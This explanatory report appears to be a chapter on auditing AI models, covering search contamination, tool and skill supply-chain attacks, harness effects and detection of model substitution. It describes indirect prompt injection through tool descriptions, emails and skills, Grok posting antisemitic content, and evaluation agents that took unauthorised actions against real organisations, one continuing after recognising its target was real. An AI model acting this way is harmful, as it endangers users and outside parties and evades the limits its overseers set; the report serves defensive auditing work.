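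Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across the whole web, using six medical benchmarks. On one benchmark, an agent found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Their estimate that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4% seems too high. It appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on those with no sign of a leak. But they counted only three questions for which the agent found an explicit answer, which could add at most two points. The rest of the four-point gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the questions with and without signs of a leak.

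A high leakage rate may barely raise a model's score if the model can already answer nearly all the questions without searching. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Auditors should also run the test without search, because a model may answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models without search tools on questions meant to test searching. One model still solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a popular benchmark of this kind, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. The paper's own benchmark uses recent questions and replaces them regularly, so models have less chance to learn the answers in training.

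The same problem could affect a safety audit. If the auditors of Plover publish their questions with model answers, Plover may find them in a later live test and appear to have improved. Keeping some questions private would prevent this. Many benchmarks contain a marker so that developers can leave them out of training data, but Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed. They recommend filtering sources, checking the logs for test questions and reporting both. Wang and colleagues propose that all agents search the same closed collection, which amounts to a snapshot test.

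### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's apology, which blamed an update to code that runs before the model receives a post and called this "independent of the underlying language model".

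According to xAI, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally restored some old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that it stayed live for 16 hours. In the earlier notation, the update changed c but not w, and the new c gave the posts in d more influence over the answers.

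To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The ablations pointed to three instructions, quoted by Willison (2025). One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, another to match the tone of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. A reviewer might have approved the last two without much thought, but they became dangerous when the post was extremist, because Grok matched its tone.

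This is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model. Ablations can show that Grok wouldn't have behaved this way without the instructions, but they can't show that the model played no part. Another model with the same instructions might have refused to imitate a Nazi. PolitiFact reports that Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a weakness of the model. A crossed test would give several models the same three instructions and the same posts.

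A week later, xAI reported a related problem with its newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier episode and answered "MechaHitler" (Willison quotes the company's explanation). xAI changed the prompts again. A snapshot from the start of July could not have revealed the problem, because the chatbot's earlier answers only later became part of the data that its successor read.

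### A worked example with 500 questions

Suppose an auditor asks Plover 500 questions, first with web search turned off and then with it on, and saves all the pages Plover retrieves. Five answers (1%) are harmful without search, compared with 25 (5%) with search.

The 95% confidence intervals, by Wilson's method (which works well for small percentages), are 0.4% to 2.3% without search and 3.4% to 7.3% with it. Because the auditor asked the same questions both times, the best comparison uses the questions whose result changed. If 4 questions got a harmful answer both times, 1 only without search and 21 only with it, the difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval from about 2.2 to 5.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

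At such low rates, the judge's errors also matter. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag about five of the 500 even if Plover had made no mistakes, which would account for the entire first result. A person can read all 30 flagged answers. Finding harmful answers that the judge missed takes more work, because the auditor has to read a sample of the other 970.

Auditors can use the saved pages to help explain the 5%. For example, the search might have returned a misleading page for 20 of the 500 questions, with 10 harmful answers among those 20 and 15 among the other 480. The rate of harmful answers would then be 50% with a misleading page (h_bad) and about 3.1% without one (h_ok), and the share of questions with a misleading page (q) would be 4%.

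Three months later, another auditor repeats the live test with the same questions and finds 39 harmful answers, or 7.8%. That is above the top of the first interval, but neither auditor necessarily made a mistake. The interval accounts for the choice of questions and for chance in the answers, but it assumes that the web hasn't changed since the first test. If misleading pages now turn up for 50 questions instead of 20, and Plover responds to each kind of page exactly as before, the formula predicts 25 harmful answers from those 50 questions and 14 from the other 450, for a total of 39.

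The second auditor can check this explanation by replaying the pages saved from the first run. If Plover again gives about 25 harmful answers, the difference probably comes from a change in the pages or their ranking. If it gives about 39, Plover or the software around it has more likely changed.

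## How do auditors test a model that calls tools or loads skills?

A model that only searches the web can repeat false claims it finds there. If it can also send email or delete files, it may act on those claims, so auditors have to examine its actions as well as its answers.

### What a model knows about a tool

A language model relies on its harness, the software around it, to run tools. The harness puts each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a form for its arguments into the model's input. The form for Plover's web search might require a piece of text called `query` and have an optional field for the maximum number of results. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a completed form. The harness then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

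The model chooses between tools by their descriptions and never sees their code. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence when the model uses that tool and what information the tool receives. A description can also affect how the model uses other tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together. If someone writes in a calendar tool's description that users like the calendar company to be copied on every email, the model may copy the company on emails it sends with a different tool. A malware scanner probably wouldn't flag this sentence, just as it wouldn't flag an instruction added to Plover's chat template.

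The tool's result is also text from someone else. An outsider who can't alter the tool may still control part of its output. For example, anyone who emails the user controls what the model reads when it opens the message. Planting instructions in such content is called indirect prompt injection. Checking the format of a tool call gives little protection against it, because software can confirm that `query` contains text but not that the idea for the query came from the user.

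### Skills and MCP servers

A skill is a downloadable package for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, contains plain-language instructions, and many skills add scripts. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) describes how an agent uses one. The model reads `SKILL.md`, which may give a command with gaps to fill, such as the city name in a travel skill. The model fills the gaps from the user's request or from something it has read, and the harness runs the command with the user's privileges. Whatever the script prints goes back into the model's input. The skill's author therefore controls the instructions and the code, but an outsider may control what goes into the gaps.

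The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools, usually on a server that someone else runs. The server sends the names, descriptions and forms when the harness connects to it. Its operator can change all of these, and the code behind them, without the user downloading anything. A registry of MCP servers may hold little more than a description and an address for each, so an auditor can save the descriptions but can't read the code. (Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the auditor can read it.)

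Some skill registries link to skills stored elsewhere. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that ClawHub, the main registry for the OpenClaw agent, stores its own skills, but skills.sh and SkillsDirectory send users to GitHub repositories. They found 121 listed skills that led to seven abandoned repositories. An outsider could have taken over each repository by registering the former owner's account name, so the researchers registered the names themselves.

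### Auditing an assistant with 20 tools

Suppose Saltmarsh turns Plover into an office assistant with 20 tools, including web search, a file reader, a calendar and email. The auditor starts by listing what each tool's permissions allow it to do, such as read files, contact other computers, start programs or use passwords. This may be more than the tool's description mentions. For example, a tool that "sends meeting reminders" may have access to the whole mailbox. A tool that runs any command the model writes can do almost everything on the list.

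Next, the auditor saves the exact names, descriptions and forms that the model receives, and uses the saved text throughout the test. Otherwise an MCP server's operator could edit a description halfway through, and the results before and after the edit wouldn't be comparable.

The auditor then replaces the real services with simulated ones. For example, a simulated email tool accepts a message and reports success but sends nothing. It also has to store the message, because a model that checks its outbox should find it there. Some of the simulated emails and files should contain misleading text or planted instructions. Others should contain fake passwords and confidential documents, so the auditor can tell whether the model passes them on.

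The assistant now carries out the same tasks with different sets of tools. Suppose it sends a confidential file to an outsider in 15 of 300 tasks when it has all 20 tools, but never when it has only one. The auditor repeats the tasks 20 times, removing a different tool each time. The leaks stop when either the file reader or email is removed, and removing any other tool makes little difference, so the leaks need both. These repeats take 6,000 runs, whereas testing every pair of tools would take 57,000.

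This shortcut fails when one tool can do another's job. If the assistant can also upload files to a website, removing the email tool may not reduce the leaks at all, because the assistant can upload the file instead. The auditor would have to run the test with every tool that can send data removed, and can find these tools in the list of permissions.

Finally, the auditor tests combinations of tools directly, starting with those whose permissions together would allow serious harm.

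### Why separate approvals aren't enough

A set of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Twenty tools give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and just over a million possible sets of any size. If each of the 300 tasks takes a minute, one computer would need about 40 days to run them all on every pair and 238 days to run them all on every triple. Adding a twenty-first tool creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, and an auditor who approves the new tool after testing it alone has examined none of them.

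Approving tools one at a time can also miss every violation of a policy. Suppose Saltmarsh's policy forbids any assistant that can both read private files and contact outsiders. If six of the 20 tools can read private files, seven others can contact outsiders and none can do both, every tool complies on its own, but 6 × 7 = 42 of the 190 possible pairs break the policy. Software can find these pairs from the list of permissions without running the model.

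Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, checked 1,520 skills from ClawHub for forbidden combinations of capabilities. They used text patterns to infer which of eight capabilities each skill had, and defined ten combinations as forbidden. Individually, 651 of the skills had none of these combinations, but 47,075 of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills (22.25%) had at least one.

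Most of these matches were false alarms. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 cases in which a pair matched a forbidden combination, and human reviewers judged whether each was a real risk. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. That would make roughly 4% of all pairs risky, if the matches for one pair tend to be right or wrong together. The reviewers could see the verdicts of two language models, and they upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed. The models may have been right, or the reviewers may have deferred to them.

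Every forbidden combination of three capabilities contains a forbidden combination of two. Any set of skills that breaks the policy therefore includes a single skill or a pair that already breaks it, so a permission check for this policy doesn't need to examine triples of skills. Triples matter for harms the policy doesn't list, and finding those harms requires running the model.

An assistant's permissions show what it could do, but not whether it will. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a program and run it, three times in each of three conditions that differed only in the skills in the prompt. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with two unrelated skills, and 11 of 18 with two skills whose capabilities matched the request, so the matching skills didn't make them more willing. The choice of model mattered much more. In a separate test with the same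 request, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program in all nine trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually only downloaded it.

These experiments show that an auditor should repeat the tests when the developer changes the model, even if all the tools stay the same. They can't show how much danger the skills add, because the Claude models already had a command-line tool that could do the whole job, and the other six models had no working tools and could only reply in text.

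### How many published skills are malicious

Studies of skill registries in 2026 put the share of bad skills anywhere from less than 0.2% to nearly half, mainly because they count different things. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted skills they had confirmed as malicious. Li and colleagues counted unintended flaws they had confirmed by hand. Most of the higher figures are based on alerts from automated scanners, including those in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) and those Xiong and Zhang (2026) collected in *After the Party*.

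| Study | Skills examined | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 0.16% | Confirmed malicious skills |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 from ClawHub | 0.65% | Confirmed flaws in the skill's own code |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 from skills.sh | 19.3% | Alerts from at least one scanner |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 14,244 from ClawHub | 41.9% | Alerts from OpenClaw's scanner |
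| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | All that its authors collected from ClawHub | Over 30% | "Suspicious" or "malicious" labels on the platform |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 from ClawHub | 39.0% | Alerts from at least one of three scanners |

Another widely quoted figure comes from the security company Snyk, which examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Holzbauer and colleagues report that Snyk found critical flaws in 13.4% of them and lesser problems, such as access keys left in the files, in 36.82%. The title of Snyk's report mentions 1,467 malicious payloads. But 1,467 is 36.82% of 3,984, so Snyk apparently used "malicious" in the title for the same skills that Holzbauer and colleagues describe as having lesser problems.

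Liu and colleagues have the strongest evidence of malice. They used text patterns and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380. They ran these in isolation with fake passwords, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them from one attacker. The true number is probably higher, because the team didn't run the rest of the skills and stopped each run after 60 seconds.

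That study didn't cover ClawHub, where attackers ran a large campaign in early 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy CERT, a security response team, traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which published 677. A publisher needed only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old. ClawHub listed 18,412 skills a month later, so the campaign's skills may have made up over 6% of the registry at their peak. A few accounts can quickly change a registry's share of malicious skills, so a figure from one registry is a poor guide to another, or to the same registry a few months later. None of these figures covers MCP servers, which Liu and colleagues left out because they work differently.

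### Flaws that an outsider can use

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Li and colleagues checked whether skills relied on packages with publicly known vulnerabilities. Of the skills whose packages they could identify, 49.6% did, but text from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were much easier to exploit. The researchers exploited 21 of the 22 they tried in an isolated environment.

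They also gave a working agent 200 of the flagged skills, along with outside content that contained a planted command. The command ran in 97 cases, but it reached a flaw in the skill in only 10. Nearly always, the agent had copied the planted text into a command line, which ran part of it before the skill started. Even a flawless skill wouldn't have prevented this, so the harness has to pass the text to the skill without letting the command line interpret it.

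In contrast, when Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions for Claude models, the models followed them in none of 27 trials. The two results are compatible because a hidden instruction works only if the model obeys it, whereas the command line will run a piece of text if the model just copies it into the wrong place. An auditor who tests only whether the model obeys planted instructions could miss the second problem.

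### Scanners that disagree

Scanners also differ in which skills they flag as suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on skills from ClawHub, where 24,148 skills were flagged by at least one scanner and 446 by all three.

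Some disagreement between scanners is reasonable, since one may look for known malware and another for risky instructions. Xiong and Zhang checked the alerts by having two reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers decided that 69 needed a closer look. The scanner based on a language model caught about 61% of these skills, VirusTotal 25% and a static code scanner 22%. These shares are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample came. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

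The reviewers were looking for anything that deserved human attention, so these results don't measure how well the scanners detect malware. The 276 skills were also unusual, because the researchers could include only those unchanged since March 2026. Still, the test shows that an auditor can't treat agreement between scanners as proof that a skill is safe.

The scanners rarely label a skill "malicious". In Xiong and Zhang's data, the language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious, together about 8% of the skills. Three months earlier, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it scanned. The registry grew a great deal in between, and the two teams may have counted VirusTotal's labels differently.

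Holzbauer and colleagues argue that most alerts are false because scanners examine a skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but may be normal in a password manager's repository. They used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged skills with the surrounding projects, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

The 0.52% figure probably understates the problem. An attacker could write a project that matches a malicious skill, and the model read only a small part of each project. The researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the repositories could be malicious, at 95% confidence. They also excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding GitHub project to compare, so the 0.52% can't be used to correct the 46.8% of skills that they say ClawHub's own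 reports flag.

### The same model in two harnesses

The harness can change a test result as much as the tools can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's input. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

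| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so the fairest comparisons are within a row, where the effort level is the same. Changing the harness changes the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

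OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra confirm that such settings can greatly affect scores.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. A fair comparison would have used Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

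A safety audit can underestimate a model if the harness is weak. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model can complete a long, harmful task, using a harness that discards the model's reasoning after every step. The model may fail because its plan is discarded too, then succeed in a product that retains the plan. To test how a product behaves, an auditor should use that product's harness. To test what the model is capable of, the auditor should also try the strongest harness available. The audit report should state which harness produced each result.

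### Simulated services and live systems

A simulated service can do only what its author thought of. Real emails bounce, websites change their forms, and people send unexpected replies. A model that does well in a simulation may make a serious mistake when a real service returns something strange. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Live tests avoid these problems, but they can affect people who never agreed to take part.

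In 2026, during tests of whether models could break into computer systems, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to the *Incident Report* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only the caution of the people involved had prevented it. Staff discovered the activity through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

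Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company providing the test environment had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but an older model recognised this and continued.

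These cases also show a problem with realistic simulations. Test designers make simulated targets look real so that the results will apply to real ones. But Anthropic points out that a realistic target gives the model no sign that it has left the simulation, which makes an accidental connection more dangerous. The numbers show that a sentence in the prompt can't replace a network barrier, but they can't be used to predict what assistants will do in ordinary use, because the models had been asked to attack computer systems and were running without the usual safeguards.

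Auditors can get some of the realism of a live test at lower risk. For Plover's assistant, the auditor could replay saved web pages and simulate every action that changes something, such as sending an email. Even read-only access to the live web is risky, because a search query can carry confidential text to an outsider. If the test needs live pages, the assistant should use fake documents, and a gateway should allow connections only to approved addresses and record each request.

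Before the test, the auditor should try to reach other addresses from inside the test environment and confirm that every attempt fails. Someone should also monitor the test while it runs and be able to stop it. AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its own tests, and Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose its problem.

The auditor can then test the assistant with the real email service on a small scale, using only the auditor's own accounts. The assistant would have to deal with real delays, errors and message formats. The auditor should set the service to reject any other recipient.

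## How can an auditor detect that something has changed since the audit?

Suppose an auditor approved Plover in January, and in June a customer asks whether the approval still applies. If the customer has Plover's files, the auditor can compare them with the January copies and determine definitively whether those files have changed. If Saltmarsh runs the model on its own servers, the auditor can only compare the model's answers with earlier ones, or with those of a trusted copy, and judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

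### Comparing files

The usual way to compare two files is to compare their hashes. Git usually computes its commit identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, the most common hash function today, so it is sensible to record SHA-256 hashes as well.

The auditor also has to decide which files to hash. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry specialists in software security, lists this as an open question for language models. For Plover, a hash of the weights alone would not change if someone edited the chat template. The auditor should record a separate hash for each of the five files and for the extra file that the custom code downloads, plus the version of every library used in the test. Separate hashes show which file has changed.

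A hash can change without any change in the model's behaviour. If Saltmarsh corrects the spelling of a comment in `modeling_plover.py`, or saves the same weights in another format, the hash will change even though the model gives the same answers. A matching hash shows only that the content hasn't changed, not that it is safe.

### Signatures and component lists

A published hash is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash beside it. Publishers can guard against this by digitally signing the hash with a private key, so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a model-signing project that signs a list of the hashes of a model's files, so one signature covers the whole folder.

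Publishers can lose private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a signing service supported by the OpenSSF project, reduces this problem by issuing a short-lived key to someone who logs in with an existing account. It also records each signature in a public log, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains. If somebody takes over Saltmarsh's account and signs a malicious version of Plover, the signature will be valid, but Saltmarsh's staff can find it in the log.

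A signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are safe. The people behind the false privacy filter could have signed their repository with their own account, and the signature would have passed every check. It would have helped only users who noticed that the signer wasn't OpenAI.

A component list names the parts of a piece of software, usually with their versions and hashes. Two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe AI models and datasets. Programs can read these lists, so an organisation that learns of a flaw in one library can quickly find every model that uses it. An auditor can also compare January's list with June's to see what has changed. But the list contains only what the publisher declares. If Saltmarsh leaves out the file that Plover's code downloads, the list will stay the same however often that file changes.

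In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, Brandes (2026) treats signatures and component lists as evidence for deciding whether to admit a component. He grades how firmly an organisation has identified a component on a scale from 0, for a reference that can change, such as a branch name, to 3, for a pinned version backed by signatures or similar checks. The required grade depends on what the component can do. A model that runs custom code in a production system needs a 3, while a demonstration in a sandbox needs only a 1. This is one researcher's proposal, not an established standard, but it fits Plover well. Pinning would be enough for a trial on an isolated computer, but a company that gives Plover access to its email should ask for more.

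Good figures are lacking on how many publishers sign their models, but indirect evidence suggests that the practice is immature. At the 2024 summit, participants were still asking how to tell whether a copy of Meta's Llama on Hugging Face was really Llama. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research that calls integrity checks an unresolved problem and proposes signing as a remedy. Some of that research may be out of date, so it can't show how common signing is now.

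### Comparing a served model with a reference

Suppose Saltmarsh also offers Plover over a network, and the auditor has a copy of the weights. The auditor can't hash the served model, and single answers vary by chance, so the test has to compare a large set of answers from the served model with a large set from the copy.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to do this with a two-sample test. The auditor puts about 25 prompts to both the service and the reference copy, and collects roughly ten answers per prompt from each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they agree. "The harbour opens at nine" and "The harbour opens at ten" agree at four of five words (the real test compares tokens or characters). The distance between the two sets is then

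A_ref + A_service − 2 × A_between

where A_ref is the average agreement between two reference answers, A_service is the average between two answers from the service, and A_between is the average between one of each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, measures the distance between them, and repeats this many times. The test flags the service if the original distance is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, so it will wrongly flag an unchanged service about 5% of the time.

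The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% on models they had quantized (compressed by storing the weights less precisely) or watermarked. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model, a difference that rarely matters to users.

They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, the test flagged 11, and each test cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's services passed, though the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The providers have had two years to change their services, so these results may be out of date.

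### Honest differences and partial substitution

An honest service can still be flagged. Providers choose their own settings for how randomly a model picks words, how strongly it avoids repetition and which system prompt it receives, and they often don't publish them. Even trivial differences can trigger a flag. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the two-sample test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it flagged the service every time. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer, and restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

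A dishonest provider may substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Zhu and colleagues designed a test for this that needs one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are to that model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts the ranks should be evenly spread.

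The test's power (its chance of detecting a substitution), averaged over every possible share of substituted answers from none to all, was between 39% and 64% for models quantized to 4 bits, but only 5% to 13% for 8 bits. An auditor who uses this test will therefore usually miss 8-bit quantization, although it may also do less harm than 4-bit quantization.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate honest settings from substitution. Their reasoning is that an unusual setting makes all of a service's answers slightly odd, whereas partial substitution makes a few of them very odd. They run the claimed model locally and score how surprising each answer is to it:

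z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

For each token in the answer, s is how surprising the token was, H is how surprising the model's choice would be on average at that point, and σ² is the variance. A score near zero means a typical answer. To remove the shift that affects every answer, the auditor adjusts the temperature, which controls randomness, until the scores of all 200 answers add up to about zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

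If the scores followed a normal distribution, an average of only about 0.27 in 200 honest answers would score above 3. Legitimate configurations produce more than that, so Mei and colleagues generated answers under 16 to 19 of them and set the limit high enough for all of them to pass. The limit is five to eight answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers, and the test flags a service only if more answers than that score above 3.

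On 26 services that Mei and colleagues judged honest, the test's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the other model was the previous release of the same model. In one of those settings, its detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The two older tests detected nothing at the 10% rate once they had been adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

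The company that developed the new test made that comparison, using adapted versions of the older tests. Mei and colleagues also created the dishonest services, by mixing answers from two models, so the test has not yet been shown to work against a provider that is trying to hide something. Still, their results make it harder to interpret the 11 services flagged in 2024. Gao and colleagues allowed for two levels of numerical precision but not for differences in system prompts or repetition settings, so some of the 11 may simply have had unusual settings.

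An auditor can't run the weights of a closed model, but can sometimes compare a service's answers with those from the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the three resellers they tested.

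Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models. Of 24 models sold by the three resellers, 11 failed the check and another three differed substantially from the official version. They warn that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is running but can't prove it, and that passing once doesn't show that the service will stay the same. Their findings concern an unofficial market and shouldn't be applied to ordinary cloud providers.

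### Monitoring a service for changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare its answers with its own earlier ones, without a trusted copy. Some services return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of the top few tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent the letter "x" once an hour to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded these numbers for the first token of the reply. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages.

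Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. The true rate may be higher, because they counted only large shifts. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 of the 37 affected models with openly available weights. They had no independent record against which to check the suspected changes. Of the four providers they contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

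*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of replies, because only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always picks the most probable token, so repeated replies to the same input usually start with the same token. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the first token varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which only one of the two appears. The researchers find these "border inputs" by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies.

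One border input isn't enough to show that a model has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, even though nothing has changed. With five border inputs, the chance that every one gives three identical replies is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The researchers used five inputs and three replies for each.

A 23-day study of 53 services found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per service per year. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a switch from a Mistral model to a different, larger one. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 5, and the study covered cheaper services than most businesses use, so it doesn't show that changes have become more frequent since 2025.

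The table compares the five tests. The yearly costs assume hourly monitoring at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Test | Reference | Requests to the service | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Known weights or earlier answers | 200–250 | Under $1 per test | Harmless formatting can trigger it |
| Rank test | Local copy of the model | 100 | Not reported | Misses most 8-bit quantization |
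| API-TAIL | Local copy of the model | 200 | Under $0.16, plus up to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | Can miss the previous release of the same model |
| Log probabilities | Earlier log probabilities | 1 an hour | $0.14 a year | Most services don't return them |
| Border inputs | Earlier answers | 15 | $2.20 a year | 22% of services had no usable inputs |

The last two tests can detect a single small step of further training. New hardware or software can also trigger them, and neither test shows what has changed, so they are best used to prompt a fuller audit.

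### Providers that treat auditors differently

All these tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider that recognises the test prompts could send them to the genuine model and other users' prompts to a cheaper one. An hourly message of just the letter "x" is easy to recognise, and so are most border inputs. The rank test and API-TAIL use ordinary conversations, which are much harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the rank test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could reroute only the prompts likely to give unusual ranks.

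Ordinary prompts don't help if the provider recognises the auditor's account, so an auditor can send requests through several customers' accounts at irregular times. The auditor can also ask customers for answers they have already received, which the provider can't change. API-TAIL can work with these because it needs only the prompts and the answers.

Providers can also make a test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which rules out one-token requests. OpenAI may have done this for reasons unrelated to testing.

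A provider may substitute another model for only part of its traffic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, a method that estimates the share of traffic affected and tries to identify the substitute. IRIS relies on the responses to the auditor's own requests, so it too can be misled if the provider treats those requests differently.

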